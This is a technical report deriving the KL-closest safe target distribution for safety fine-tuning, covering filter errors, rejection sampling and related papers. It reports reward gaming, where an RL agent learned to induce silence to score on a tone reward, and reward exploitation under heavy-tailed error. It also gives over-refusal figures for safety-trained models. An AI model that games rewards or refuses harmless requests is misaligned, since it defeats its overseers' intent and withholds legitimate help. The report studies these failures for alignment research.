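# KL-optimal safe target distributions for fine-tuning language models, and whether training can reach them

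## Deriving the safe distribution closest to the original model

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Let p_ref(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before safety fine-tuning, the further training that is meant to stop a model from giving harmful responses. A safety filter, which is a fixed classifier, marks each prompt-response pair as accepted or rejected. For now, we consider a single prompt, drop x from the notation, and let S be the set of responses the filter accepts. The fine-tuned model should give only responses in S, so the candidate targets are the distributions r that put all their probability on S.

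There are a great many of them. A model that meets every request with the same four-word refusal satisfies the rule, provided the refusal passes the filter, and so does a model that replies to everything with a harmless remark about the weather. A better candidate keeps more of the original model. The usual measure of how much has changed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(r || p_ref) = Σ r(y) log( r(y) / p_ref(y) )

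KL(r || p_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from r, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under r and its probability under the reference model. It is zero if r and p_ref agree and positive otherwise. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. The problem is to find the distribution r on S that minimizes KL(r || p_ref).

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters because every candidate r gives rejected responses probability zero. If the reference model gives even one of those responses a positive probability, KL(p_ref || r) is infinite for every candidate and cannot rank them. KL(r || p_ref) stays finite, so it can rank them.

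### The lemma and its proof

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, a paper on restoring the safety of reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer) with data that the models generate themselves, give the solution as Lemma 4.1. It needs two definitions. The acceptance rate α is the probability that a response drawn from the reference model passes the filter, so α is the sum of p_ref(y) over S. The native target, p_ref+, is the reference model's distribution conditioned on passing: p_ref+(y) = p_ref(y) / α for y in S, and zero elsewhere. Anyone who draws responses from the reference model and throws away the rejected ones is sampling from p_ref+. The lemma states that every distribution r on S satisfies

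KL(r || p_ref) = −log α + KL(r || p_ref+)

The proof begins by shortening the sum. Since r gives rejected responses no probability, and 0 log 0 counts as 0, only the terms for y in S remain. On S the definition of the native target can be turned round to read p_ref(y) = α p_ref+(y), and substituting this gives

KL(r || p_ref) = Σ r(y) log( r(y) / (α p_ref+(y)) )

The logarithm of the quotient splits into −log α and log( r(y) / p_ref+(y) ), each weighted by r(y) in the sum. Because −log α is the same for every response and the probabilities r(y) add up to one, the first term sums to −log α. The second sums to KL(r || p_ref+) by definition, which completes the proof of the identity.

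The term −log α does not depend on r, so minimising the total means minimising KL(r || p_ref+). This divergence is never negative. Its negative, −KL(r || p_ref+), is the average of log(p_ref+(y) / r(y)) under r. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is at most the logarithm of the average ratio, which is at most log 1 = 0. Equality requires the ratio to be constant, and since both distributions sum to one, the constant must be one. So r = p_ref+ is the unique minimiser.

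The −log α term is the same for every safe distribution r. It is zero if the reference model's responses always pass, 0.693 nats if half of them pass, and 6.908 nats if one in a thousand does. Each tenfold fall in α adds 2.303 nats. The remaining term, KL(r || p_ref+), is the excess KL, which depends on r. Lee and colleagues use it to compare sources of training data. If the target is the distribution of another model's accepted responses, the excess KL is positive unless that distribution equals p_ref+, even if the two models are the same size.

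### A prompt with four possible responses

Suppose a harmful prompt has only four possible responses, to which the reference model gives these probabilities: full compliance 0.70, partial compliance 0.20, a refusal with reasons 0.06 and a curt refusal 0.04. Only the refusals pass the filter, so α = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Dividing their probabilities by α gives the native target, which assigns 0.6 to the reasoned refusal and 0.4 to the curt one. Its distance from the reference model is −log 0.10 = 2.303 nats, the smallest possible for any distribution that passes the filter.

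A model that always refuses curtly is just as safe by the filter's standard, but its divergence is log(1 / 0.04) = 3.219 nats, which is 0.916 above the optimum. Always giving reasons has a divergence of 2.813 nats, 0.511 above the optimum, and an even split between the two refusals is only 0.020 above it. KL divergence increases much less when probability shifts slightly among accepted responses than when one of them is dropped.

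The native target keeps the odds between accepted responses as they were. Reasoned refusals were one and a half times as likely as curt ones before conditioning, and they still are afterwards. The lemma calls the native target "optimal" only in this sense. Many people would prefer a model that always explains its refusals. The lemma doesn't establish whether such a model would be better, only that it would add 0.511 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model's few refusals are mostly rude, the native target's refusals will be mostly rude as well.

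The argument also requires the reference model to refuse at least some of the time. If α = 0, the native target would require division by zero, and every distribution on S would have infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Lee and colleagues therefore assume positive acceptance for every distribution that they condition. They also assume that the space of responses is finite and that p_ref gives positive probability to every accepted response. The lemma doesn't need this last condition, because any r that gives positive probability to a response with zero reference probability has infinite divergence and so can't be the minimiser, but the condition keeps the comparisons with other models' targets finite.

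A standard language model gives every finite string of tokens (words or pieces of words) some probability, so an acceptance rate of exactly zero is mostly a theoretical concern, but a very small one is a real possibility. At α = 0.000001, the lemma still holds, and the target's KL divergence from the reference model is 13.8 nats. The target then preserves the relative probabilities of responses that the model gives only once in a million tries. There is little reason to preserve these, and collecting even one such response takes about a million draws. Although the lemma holds at any α, the reason for wanting to stay close to the reference model weakens as α shrinks.

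### Replacing the rule by a reward

Much fine-tuning by reinforcement learning works with a reward and a penalty where the lemma has a strict rule. Let R(y) be the reward for response y, and let β be a positive number that sets the price of departing from the reference model. The objective is to choose r, now free to put probability anywhere, so as to maximise

J(r) = (average of R under r) − β KL(r || p_ref)

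The solution is the reference distribution tilted towards high reward, r_β(y) = p_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof resembles that of the lemma. Taking logarithms of the definition and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log( r_β(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Put this into J(r), and the two terms containing p_ref cancel, leaving

J(r) = β log Z − β KL(r || r_β)

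The first term is constant, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when r = r_β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) makes the same argument for an agent's whole trajectory and remarks that it is mathematically the standard justification of variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution by minimising a KL divergence.

Now let the reward be 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. Each accepted response has its weight multiplied by exp(1/β) and each rejected one keeps its weight, so the acceptance rate of the tilted distribution is

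α exp(1/β) / (1 − α + α exp(1/β))

In the four-response example this comes to 0.451 at β = 0.5 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1.

| | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Native target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0.70 | 0.427 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Partial compliance | 0.20 | 0.122 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Reasoned refusal | 0.06 | 0.271 | 0.5998 | 0.6 |
| Curt refusal | 0.04 | 0.180 | 0.3998 | 0.4 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.10 | 0.451 | 0.9996 | 1 |
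| KL to the reference, nats | 0 | 0.408 | 2.298 | 2.303 |

The odds between the two refusals are 3 to 2 in every column. With this reward, changing β moves probability between the accepted and rejected sets without changing the proportions within either set, so the tilted distribution conditioned on acceptance is exactly p_ref+ at any β. Dividing the numerator and denominator of r_β by exp(1/β) shows that an accepted response has probability p_ref(y) / (α + (1 − α) exp(−1/β)). As β goes to 0, this approaches p_ref(y) / α, which is the native target, and the probability of each rejected response goes to 0.

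At β = 0 the penalty disappears and the objective is the acceptance rate alone, so every distribution on S reaches the maximum, including the permanently curt model. Any positive β breaks this tie in favour of p_ref+. Whether the tilted distribution r_β converges to p_ref+ in KL divergence as β approaches 0 depends on the direction of the divergence. For every positive β, r_β gives rejected responses a little probability, so KL(r_β || p_ref+) is infinite. KL(p_ref+ || r_β) is finite and equals minus the logarithm of r_β's acceptance rate. It falls from 0.797 nats at β = 0.5 to 0.0004 nats at β = 0.1.

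A more practical difference between the rule and the reward is that the same β gives different levels of safety on different prompts. The tilt multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If one response in ten passes under the reference model, nearly all responses pass after the tilt. If only one in ten thousand passes, the acceptance rate rises to just 0.688. Under the strict rule, all responses pass in both cases, but the KL divergence from the reference model varies by prompt. A fixed β instead sets a constant trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so it leaves the most unsafe probability on the prompts where the reference model complies most readily.

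### Where the idea comes from

*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) describes the geometry behind the lemma. It treats KL divergence, which it calls I-divergence, as a counterpart of squared Euclidean distance. Given a distribution R and a convex set of distributions, the I-projection of R on the set is the member Q with the smallest I(Q || R), much like the foot of a perpendicular dropped from a point to a plane. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, which makes the I-projection unique. If two different members tied for the minimum, their average would also be in the set and would have a smaller divergence from R than either, because the divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. The distributions on S form a convex set, since a mixture of two safe distributions is safe.

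Csiszar also proved an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. Every member P of the convex set satisfies I(P || R) ≥ I(P || Q) + I(Q || R), and on a finite space the two sides are equal if linear constraints define the set. Putting all probability on S is a linear constraint, because it requires the average of the filter's mark, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, to equal 1. Lemma 4.1 is therefore a special case of Csiszar's theorem, with r as P, p_ref+ as Q and p_ref as R, since KL(p_ref+ || p_ref) = −log α. Lee and colleagues' contribution is to use the lemma as a common scale for comparing possible training targets.

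Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied the projection to language models. Given a pretrained model a and a set of required averages, they look for the distribution that meets the requirements with the smallest KL divergence from a. A requirement can be pointwise, such as that every text must be about sports, or distributional, such as that half of the texts must mention a female character. Their Theorem 1, which follows a later treatment by Csiszár and Shields, gives the solution's uniqueness, its exponential form and the Pythagorean identity. If all the requirements are pointwise, the solution has no exponential factor and is proportional to a(x)b(x), where b(x) is 1 if the text meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. Applying this to each prompt separately, with the filter as b, gives the native target.

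Their distributional case also explains the reward version. If the required average acceptance rate is 0.451 instead of the lemma's 1, the solution is proportional to p_ref(y) exp(λφ(y)), where φ(y) is the filter's mark and λ is chosen to meet the requirement. In the four-response example, λ = 2, which is 1/β for β = 0.5. The tilted distribution in the table's β = 0.5 column is therefore also a projection, the distribution closest to the reference model among those that pass the filter 45.1% of the time. As the required rate approaches 1, λ goes to infinity and β goes to 0.

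Khalifa and colleagues distinguished between a formula for the target and a model that produces it. The product a(x)b(x) gives the ratio of the probabilities of any two texts, but it does not by itself generate text. They therefore trained a second model, starting from GPT-2, to approximate the target, and reported both the KL divergence from the target to the trained model and the trained model's divergence from GPT-2.

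Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reached the same family of distributions from reinforcement learning. Maximising expected reward alone drives a model towards the few sequences that score highest, even if the reward is exactly right and exploration is perfect, because the objective does not reward variety. With the KL penalty, the optimum is r_β, which they interpret as a Bayesian posterior: the original model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while in the limit as the penalty approaches zero, the observation is treated as certain. The native target is that limit, the result of updating on the certain fact that the filter accepts the response.

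Korbak and colleagues also present the strict rule, which they credit to Khalifa and colleagues, using the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. (Their printed definition sets b to 1 for texts that contain a curse, which would produce a system that always curses, but the next sentence makes clear that they meant the reverse.) Their more lasting point is that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks. A fine-tuned model may misbehave because the filter accepted the wrong texts or because training did not get close to p_ref+, and a better training run would fix only the second problem.

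A developer may want to combine the strict rule with a reward, so that the target excludes unsafe responses absolutely and favours helpful ones among the rest. By the lemma, KL(r || p_ref) differs from KL(r || p_ref+) only by a constant for any r on S, so the combined problem is the reward problem with p_ref+ as the reference model. Its solution is proportional to p_ref+(y) exp(R(y)/β). In the example, if a reasoned refusal has a reward of 1, a curt one has a reward of 0, and β = 1, then reasoned refusals rise from 60% to 80.3% of the target, compliance stays at zero, and the excess KL is 0.095 nats.

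*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, appears to derive an optimum of this kind. The abstract reports a closed-form optimal policy for the safety alignment objective "under mild assumptions", and the conference slides describe the first step as turning a hard constraint into an equivalent unconstrained objective. Giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity would do this, since exp(−∞) = 0 gives those responses zero probability, as the filter does. If this is the construction, the optimum combines a helpfulness reward with the exclusion in Lemma 4.1, and it reduces to the native target when all safe responses earn the same reward.

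Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, give the full formula for such a combination for agents that use software tools. The model proposes repairs to its own failed attempts, and automatic verifiers score each repair on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal and validity. The training distribution is the model's own distribution over repairs, multiplied by an indicator of membership in an accepted set and by an exponential of a score, then normalised. Yin and colleagues call this a constrained projection, and it has the form just derived (their β multiplies the score, so a large β means a strong tilt). However, the accepted set contains the repairs that no other feasible candidate beats on every count, so whether a repair belongs depends on which others the model proposed. Lemma 4.1 assumes a fixed S, so it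 applies here only after the candidates have been proposed.

### What the target promises on harmless prompts

The target is supposed to lie far from the reference model on a harmful prompt. On a harmless prompt, nearly every response should pass, so the native target stays close to the reference model. If α = 0.98, its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.020 nats. Lee and colleagues sample their harmless examples from the reference model without adding an instruction to refuse, so the accepted examples come from p_ref+.

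They use this to bound the change in performance through total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Conditioning removes probability 1 − α from the rejected responses and spreads it over the accepted ones, so the absolute differences sum to 2(1 − α) and the total variation between p_ref+ and p_ref is exactly 1 − α. The average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between two distributions by at most their total variation. Replacing the reference model with the target therefore changes the average of any such score, whether correctness on a mathematics problem or a rating of politeness, by at most 1 − α.

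To see when the change comes near that limit, let A be the average score of the reference model's accepted responses and B that of its rejected ones. The reference model's average is αA + (1 − α)B and the target's is A, so the change is (1 − α)(A − B). It is zero if the filter's rejections are unrelated to the score, and it reaches the limit only if all accepted responses score at one end of the scale and all rejected ones at the other. For example, if the reference model solves a problem 70% of the time and α = 0.98, the limit allows a change of two percentage points either way, but the target's success rate must lie between 69.4% and 71.4%.

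Minimizing total variation would not have singled out the target. In the four-response example, the native target and the even split between refusals are both at a total variation of 0.9 from the reference model, because both give each refusal at least as much probability as the reference model does. Always refusing curtly is at a distance of 0.96. The uniqueness in Lemma 4.1 therefore depends on using KL divergence. The limit on scores comes from total variation and applies equally to any safe distribution that doesn't reduce the probability of any accepted response.

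The limit applies only to the target distribution, and a trained model that misses the target adds its own error. The limit is also small only on prompts where α is high. If a filter wrongly rejects 30% of the reference model's answers to harmless questions about medicines, the score can change by up to 0.30, and p_ref+ will contain none of the rejected answers, however good.

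## Choosing the filter and the reference model

The native target depends on the filter, which fixes the accepted set S, and the reference model, which fixes the relative probabilities of the outputs in S. A developer chooses both before training starts. A poor choice of either can make this KL-optimal target unsafe or useless, and training that reached the target exactly would reproduce the fault.

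### What a small error rate does to the target

The filter in the four-response example made no mistakes. Suppose instead that each of the four entries stands for many differently worded responses, and that the filter accepts all the safe ones but also 5% of the unsafe ones, measured by probability. Unsafe responses have a total probability of 0.90 under the reference model, so the filter accepts 0.045 from them and 0.10 from safe refusals. The acceptance rate is now 0.145, and 0.045 / 0.145, or 31%, of the target is unsafe.

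This is a base-rate effect, familiar from medical screening, where most positive results for a rare disease can be false alarms even if the test is good. Here safe responses are rare, so a small fraction of the many unsafe ones is large beside them. Let u be the unsafe share of the reference model's responses, f the fraction of unsafe responses that the filter wrongly accepts, and g the fraction of safe responses that it wrongly rejects. Then

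unsafe share of the target = uf / (uf + (1 − u)(1 − g))

In terms of odds, conditioning multiplies the reference model's odds of an unsafe response by f / (1 − g). In the example the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 0.45 to 1. With f at 5% and g at zero, the result varies enormously with the prompt:

| Unsafe share under the reference model | Unsafe share of the target | False-acceptance rate needed to bring the target to 1% unsafe |
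|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 31% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 83% | 0.010% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.001% |

Filter errors therefore do the most damage on prompts where the reference model complies most readily, which are the prompts that safety fine-tuning is meant to address. The KL divergence does not reveal this damage. The target is −log 0.145 = 1.931 nats from the reference model with the faulty filter and 2.303 nats with the perfect one, so the faulty filter yields a closer target even though it lets more unsafe responses through.

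If the filter also wrongly rejects half of the safe responses at random, the unsafe share rises from 31% to 47%. Wrong rejections that follow a pattern also change which kinds of safe response the target contains. For example, a reasoned refusal often describes the harm it declines to help with, and a crude filter might reject every such refusal for that reason. Even with no wrong acceptances, the target would then consist entirely of curt refusals. This permanently curt model was 0.916 nats worse than the optimum in the earlier calculation, but it is the optimum for the smaller accepted set. Training towards the target cannot restore the reasoned refusals, because the target gives them zero probability.

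Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their data depends on the accuracy of their filter. Their procedure partly protects against filter errors by generating responses to harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse, which makes unsafe candidates rare before filtering. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they trained, the filter discarded 4.84% of these candidates. If it missed 5% of the unsafe ones and rejected no safe ones, only about 0.3% of the accepted examples would be unsafe. However, the added instruction can also change the relative probabilities of accepted responses.

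### Replacing Llama-Guard-3 with WildGuard

The filter in ThinkSafe is Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. To test how much the results depend on it, Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with another classifier, WildGuard. Their safety average is the mean of four percentages: the harmful-response rates on three sets of harmful prompts, and the refusal rate on the harmless prompts of XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Lower is better for all four. The reasoning average covers four mathematics and science tests, and higher is better.

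| Model | Safety average, Llama-Guard-3 | Safety average, WildGuard | Reasoning average, Llama-Guard-3 | Reasoning average, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.65 | 29.81 | 43.97 | 44.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.05 | 4.86 | 77.18 | 77.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.50 | 5.05 | 78.42 | 78.81 |

The safety average moved by less than one percentage point across all seven models in the comparison. Most of the change for Qwen3-8B came from XSTest, where refusals rose from 1.2% to 3.2%, or five more prompts out of 250.

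So the outcome doesn't seem to depend on the particular classifier. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method works because of the instruction to refuse. That is plausible, but if so, swapping the filters is a weak test of them. Llama-Guard-3 discarded only 0.35% of Qwen3-4B's candidates for harmful prompts and 0.63% of those for harmless ones. If WildGuard discarded about as few, the two training sets would be nearly the same whichever filter was more accurate.

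Nor does agreement between filters show that either is right. Suppose that two filters each wrongly accept 5% of unsafe responses in the four-response example, and a developer keeps only what both accept. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of unsafe responses pass both, and 2.2% of the target is unsafe. If they make the same errors, the figure stays at 31%. Two classifiers trained on similar examples, with similar definitions of harm, could well be nearer the second case. People would have to read a sample of the accepted responses to find out, and the sample should come from the prompts with low acceptance rates. (Llama-Guard-3 also judged the harmful-response tests in both versions of the experiment, so any blind spot of its own could affect both columns.)

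### Accepted responses and refusals

A harm filter accepts any response it judges harmless, including many that aren't refusals. Suppose the partial compliance in the four-response example explains a general principle but omits the dangerous steps, so the filter accepts it. The acceptance rate rises to 0.30, and the target becomes 66.7% partial answers, 20% reasoned refusals and 13.3% curt refusals, at 1.204 nats from the reference model. A filter that accepts only refusals gives the earlier target, at 2.303 nats. Both targets are KL-optimal for their own accepted sets, and choosing between them is a policy decision.

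OpenAI used the broader accepted set in its 2025 work on safe completions, an approach it introduced with GPT-5. Earlier safety training had largely taught models to comply or refuse based on the request. OpenAI instead judged the output, penalising responses that broke its safety policy and rewarding the rest for helpfulness, which includes offering a safe alternative when the full answer would be dangerous. This suits requests with both innocent and harmful uses, since a general answer may be safe even when a detailed one is not.

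The method resembles the earlier combination of a strict rule and a reward, but OpenAI's penalties vary with severity, so they aren't a strict rule. In the example, if the safe partial answer earns a reward of 1, the reasoned refusal 0.5 and the curt refusal 0, then with β = 1 the target contains 79.6% partial answers, 14.5% reasoned refusals and 5.9% curt refusals.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Safety for Whom?*. They adapted the ThinkSafe procedure to a narrow policy that a model should refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. For the manipulative requests, they kept only the responses that WildGuard classified as refusals. Training Qwen3-8B on these refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests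 of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

That last number may not be due to the refusal-only filter alone, because the training data also contained no harmless prompts with ordinary answers. When López-Ávila and colleagues added such prompts, with answers generated by the model itself and checked by WildGuard, over-refusal was 5.2%, though that run also generated the refusals in a simpler way. The filter still accepted only refusals for harmful prompts. The mixture of prompts therefore seems to matter a great deal, and these runs do not isolate the effect of the filter.

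Their policy also shows a limit of ready-made filters. Llama-Guard-3's elections category covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, but not targeted persuasion. A manipulative speech with no false claims about voting could pass the filter, and conditioning on acceptance would then leave it in the target distribution. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a method that defines safety as agreement with such a classifier cannot represent a boundary that the classifier does not already encode.

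A harm filter has the opposite weakness on harmless prompts. It accepts needless refusals, such as a refusal to explain how to boil an egg, because they don't meet its definition of harm. Conditioning on the filter therefore keeps every needless refusal in the reference model and can make it more probable. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless question about medicines 20% of the time and answers it otherwise, and the filter wrongly rejects 30% of the answers. The acceptance rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76, so the target refuses 0.20 / 0.76, or 26.3%, of the time.

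A developer can fix this by requiring an answer on prompts known to be harmless, as López-Ávila and colleagues did when they checked their ordinary answers. If the filter rejects the needless refusals and accepts all the answers, the target never refuses the question, and the KL divergence is −log 0.80 = 0.223 nats. Lemma 4.1 still applies with the new accepted set. The difficulty is then deciding which prompts deserve an answer.

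### What the target inherits from the reference model

A reference model that has already had safety training is likely to refuse some prompts needlessly. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, then resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of prompts that merely look toxic, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of prompt producing similar gradients in the model, so that a training step that makes refusal more likely for one kind also does so for the other. If a developer used such a model as the reference, a harm filter would leave these refusals in the native target.

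A reference model without safety training has a different problem, because it may almost never refuse a harmful request. Lee and colleagues say that their method relies on knowledge left over from earlier safety training, and that a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no such training, may fail to produce valid refusals even when explicitly told to refuse. A low acceptance rate is then dangerous, as the last row of the base-rate table shows, and it also means more sampling. The few truly harmless responses might not be refusals either, since a base model might continue a harmful question with a list of other questions, which is harmless but useless.

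The models in the ThinkSafe experiments were well short of this extreme. Before ThinkSafe training, Llama-Guard-3 classified 32% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses and 65% of Qwen3-8B's as safe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. These are averages over many prompts, so the acceptance rate could still be near zero on some of them.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that hardly ever refuses may first need training on examples from another model or reinforcement learning with a safety reward. The developer could then use the resulting model as the reference and condition it on the filter. The new native target would be the safe distribution closest to that intermediate model, which is generally not the one closest to the original. Similarly, a checkpoint from before reasoning training might refuse more reliably, but the target would also preserve its weaker reasoning.

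### Whether staying close to the reference model keeps a model safe

So far, this report has used KL divergence to measure how much of the reference model a target preserves. Developers often also hope that keeping a model close to a familiar one will prevent it from doing anything terrible. Two papers on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty argue against relying on this.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider people whose behaviour is trustworthy, a base model that imitates them, and a fine-tuned model that stays close to the base model. The fine-tuned model can still be far from the people, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the people never take some dangerous action, while the base model and the fine-tuned model each take it 1% of the time. The divergence is 0.010 nats from the people to the base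 model and zero from the fine-tuned model to the base model, but it is infinite from the fine-tuned model to the people.

Their main theorem shows that this gap is easiest to exploit in new situations. A careful imitator with no data on how people behave in some situation gives some probability to their behaving in a simple but strange way. An agent seeking reward can then adopt a simple, nearly reward-maximising policy with only a modest increase in KL divergence. The bound on that increase grows with the complexity of the reward and of the new event, and does not otherwise depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has observed. The theorem applies to an idealised Bayesian imitator that no computer could run.

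Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an ordinary language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Under the 20-nat limit, it used its permitted divergence early to establish mutual silence, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

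A KL budget of 10 nats lets a fine-tuned model always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations, since −log(1/22,026) = 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the base model that imitates them.

The failure of the triangle inequality applies unchanged to a hard filter. If the reference model has learned a behaviour that its developers would never endorse, and the filter accepts it, the native target is close to the reference model but contains a larger proportion of that behaviour. The rest of the argument depends on an agent that searches for reward. The native target involves no such search, because conditioning multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 1/α.

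This gives a limit that a KL allowance alone does not. With α = 0.10, the native target can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most one in 100,000. Another distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model, 2.303 nats, could give that response a probability of about 20%. The protection weakens as α falls. At an acceptance rate of one in 22,000, the target can make a response 22,000 times as likely. The protection also weakens if the developer adds a reward for helpfulness, since the target then favours some accepted responses over others.

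Cohen and colleagues do not recommend abandoning KL divergence. They show that limiting total variation instead would be worse, because only reward-maximising actions would then become more probable, even if the base model imitated people perfectly. They also note that anything impossible under the base model stays impossible at any finite KL divergence. This helps little with language models, which give almost every output some probability. The hard filter does make the outputs it rejects impossible, but this helps only as far as its judgement can be trusted.

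The second objection concerns errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a model can obtain an arbitrarily large average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by occasionally producing extremely overrated responses. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for large t. Raising the probability of a reward above one million to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the huge rewards are due entirely to error, the responses are no better than before.

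A filter's score is 0 or 1, so it has no tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents this failure. They also tested two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. However, two of their other theorems are closer to the native target because they concern conditioning on a measured reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted responses falls back to that of the base model as the threshold rises without limit, because nearly all of them pass due to error. If the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without bound.

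A real safety filter uses a fixed threshold on a bounded score, so neither limit applies directly, but a stricter filter still need not give a safer target. By the odds formula, raising the threshold helps only if it lowers f / (1 − g). Suppose that in the four-response example, a stricter setting cuts wrong acceptances from 5% to 4% but begins to reject half of the safe refusals. The unsafe share of the target then rises from 31% to 42%.

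## Drawing training examples from the target

The formula for the native target gives the probability of each response, but training needs actual responses, which the developer can get by rejection sampling. For each prompt, the developer draws responses from the reference model until one passes the filter, and keeps that one. The probability of accepting a passing response y on draw k is (1 − α)^(k−1) p_ref(y), because the first k − 1 draws must all fail. Summing over k gives p_ref(y) / α, so the accepted responses follow the native target exactly.

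The average number of draws is 1/α, which is ten in the four-response example, where only the two refusals pass and α = 0.10. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the same average and adds that only conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of all the responses that satisfy the condition.

The prompts with the lowest acceptance rates require most of the draws. If half of the prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.001, the average is 501 draws per prompt, even though the average acceptance rate is about 0.25. Each draw from a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens. A developer who stops after 1,000 draws per prompt will still have no accepted sample for 37% of the prompts whose acceptance rate is 0.001.

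Faster exact methods exist for some other constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes one that avoids repeating rejected samples and uses the structure of the constraint to rule out continuations early. This works well for constraints such as a programming language's syntax, where a wrong symbol partway through can make every continuation invalid. A safety filter that evaluates only complete responses can't be used to rule out continuations early.

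### Keeping a prompt only if all five draws pass

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with a baseline that draws from the reference model without any instruction to refuse. They drew five responses per prompt and, unlike in ordinary rejection sampling, kept the prompt only if all five passed the filter. They then chose one of the five at random. If the draws are independent and each passes with probability α, a prompt is kept with probability α⁵.

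| Acceptance rate | Chance that all five pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 99.999% |

A prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9 is 59,049 times as likely to remain in the training set as one with a rate of 0.1. Lee and colleagues point out that the set therefore consists mostly of prompts the model already handles safely.

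On Qwen3-8B, this baseline ended with a safety average of 21.3%, against 19.6% before training and 4.5% for ThinkSafe (lower is safer). The poor result comes from the selection of prompts rather than from the native target. Each surviving response is still an exact draw from the native target for its prompt, since every accepted draw follows p_ref+ independently of the others. But the prompts that survive tend to be those with high acceptance rates, and the model has little to learn from them. At an acceptance rate of 0.9, the native target is only 0.105 nats from the reference model. A fairer comparison would keep drawing on every prompt until one response passed, which would take much more compute on the difficult prompts.

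### Refusal steering

ThinkSafe makes refusals common before filtering by instructing the reference model to refuse. Lee and colleagues take harmful prompts from SafeChain, an existing safety-training dataset, and insert an instruction before each one: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The reference model generates one response to each, including its reasoning. They keep the response only if Llama-Guard-3 classifies it as safe, and pair it with the original prompt, without the instruction. For each harmless prompt, they sample one response without any instruction and apply the same filter. Training on these pairs teaches the model to respond to a harmful prompt alone as the reference model did when told to refuse.

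This is a filtered version of context distillation, which trains a model to match, without a prompt, the predictions that the original model makes with the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the technique to save the space and computation that a long prompt uses.

Fine-tuning on the prompt itself makes the model more likely to produce text like the prompt, whereas prompting changes what the model produces next. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the refusal instruction would instead teach the model to write refusal instructions, when the developer wants it to refuse.

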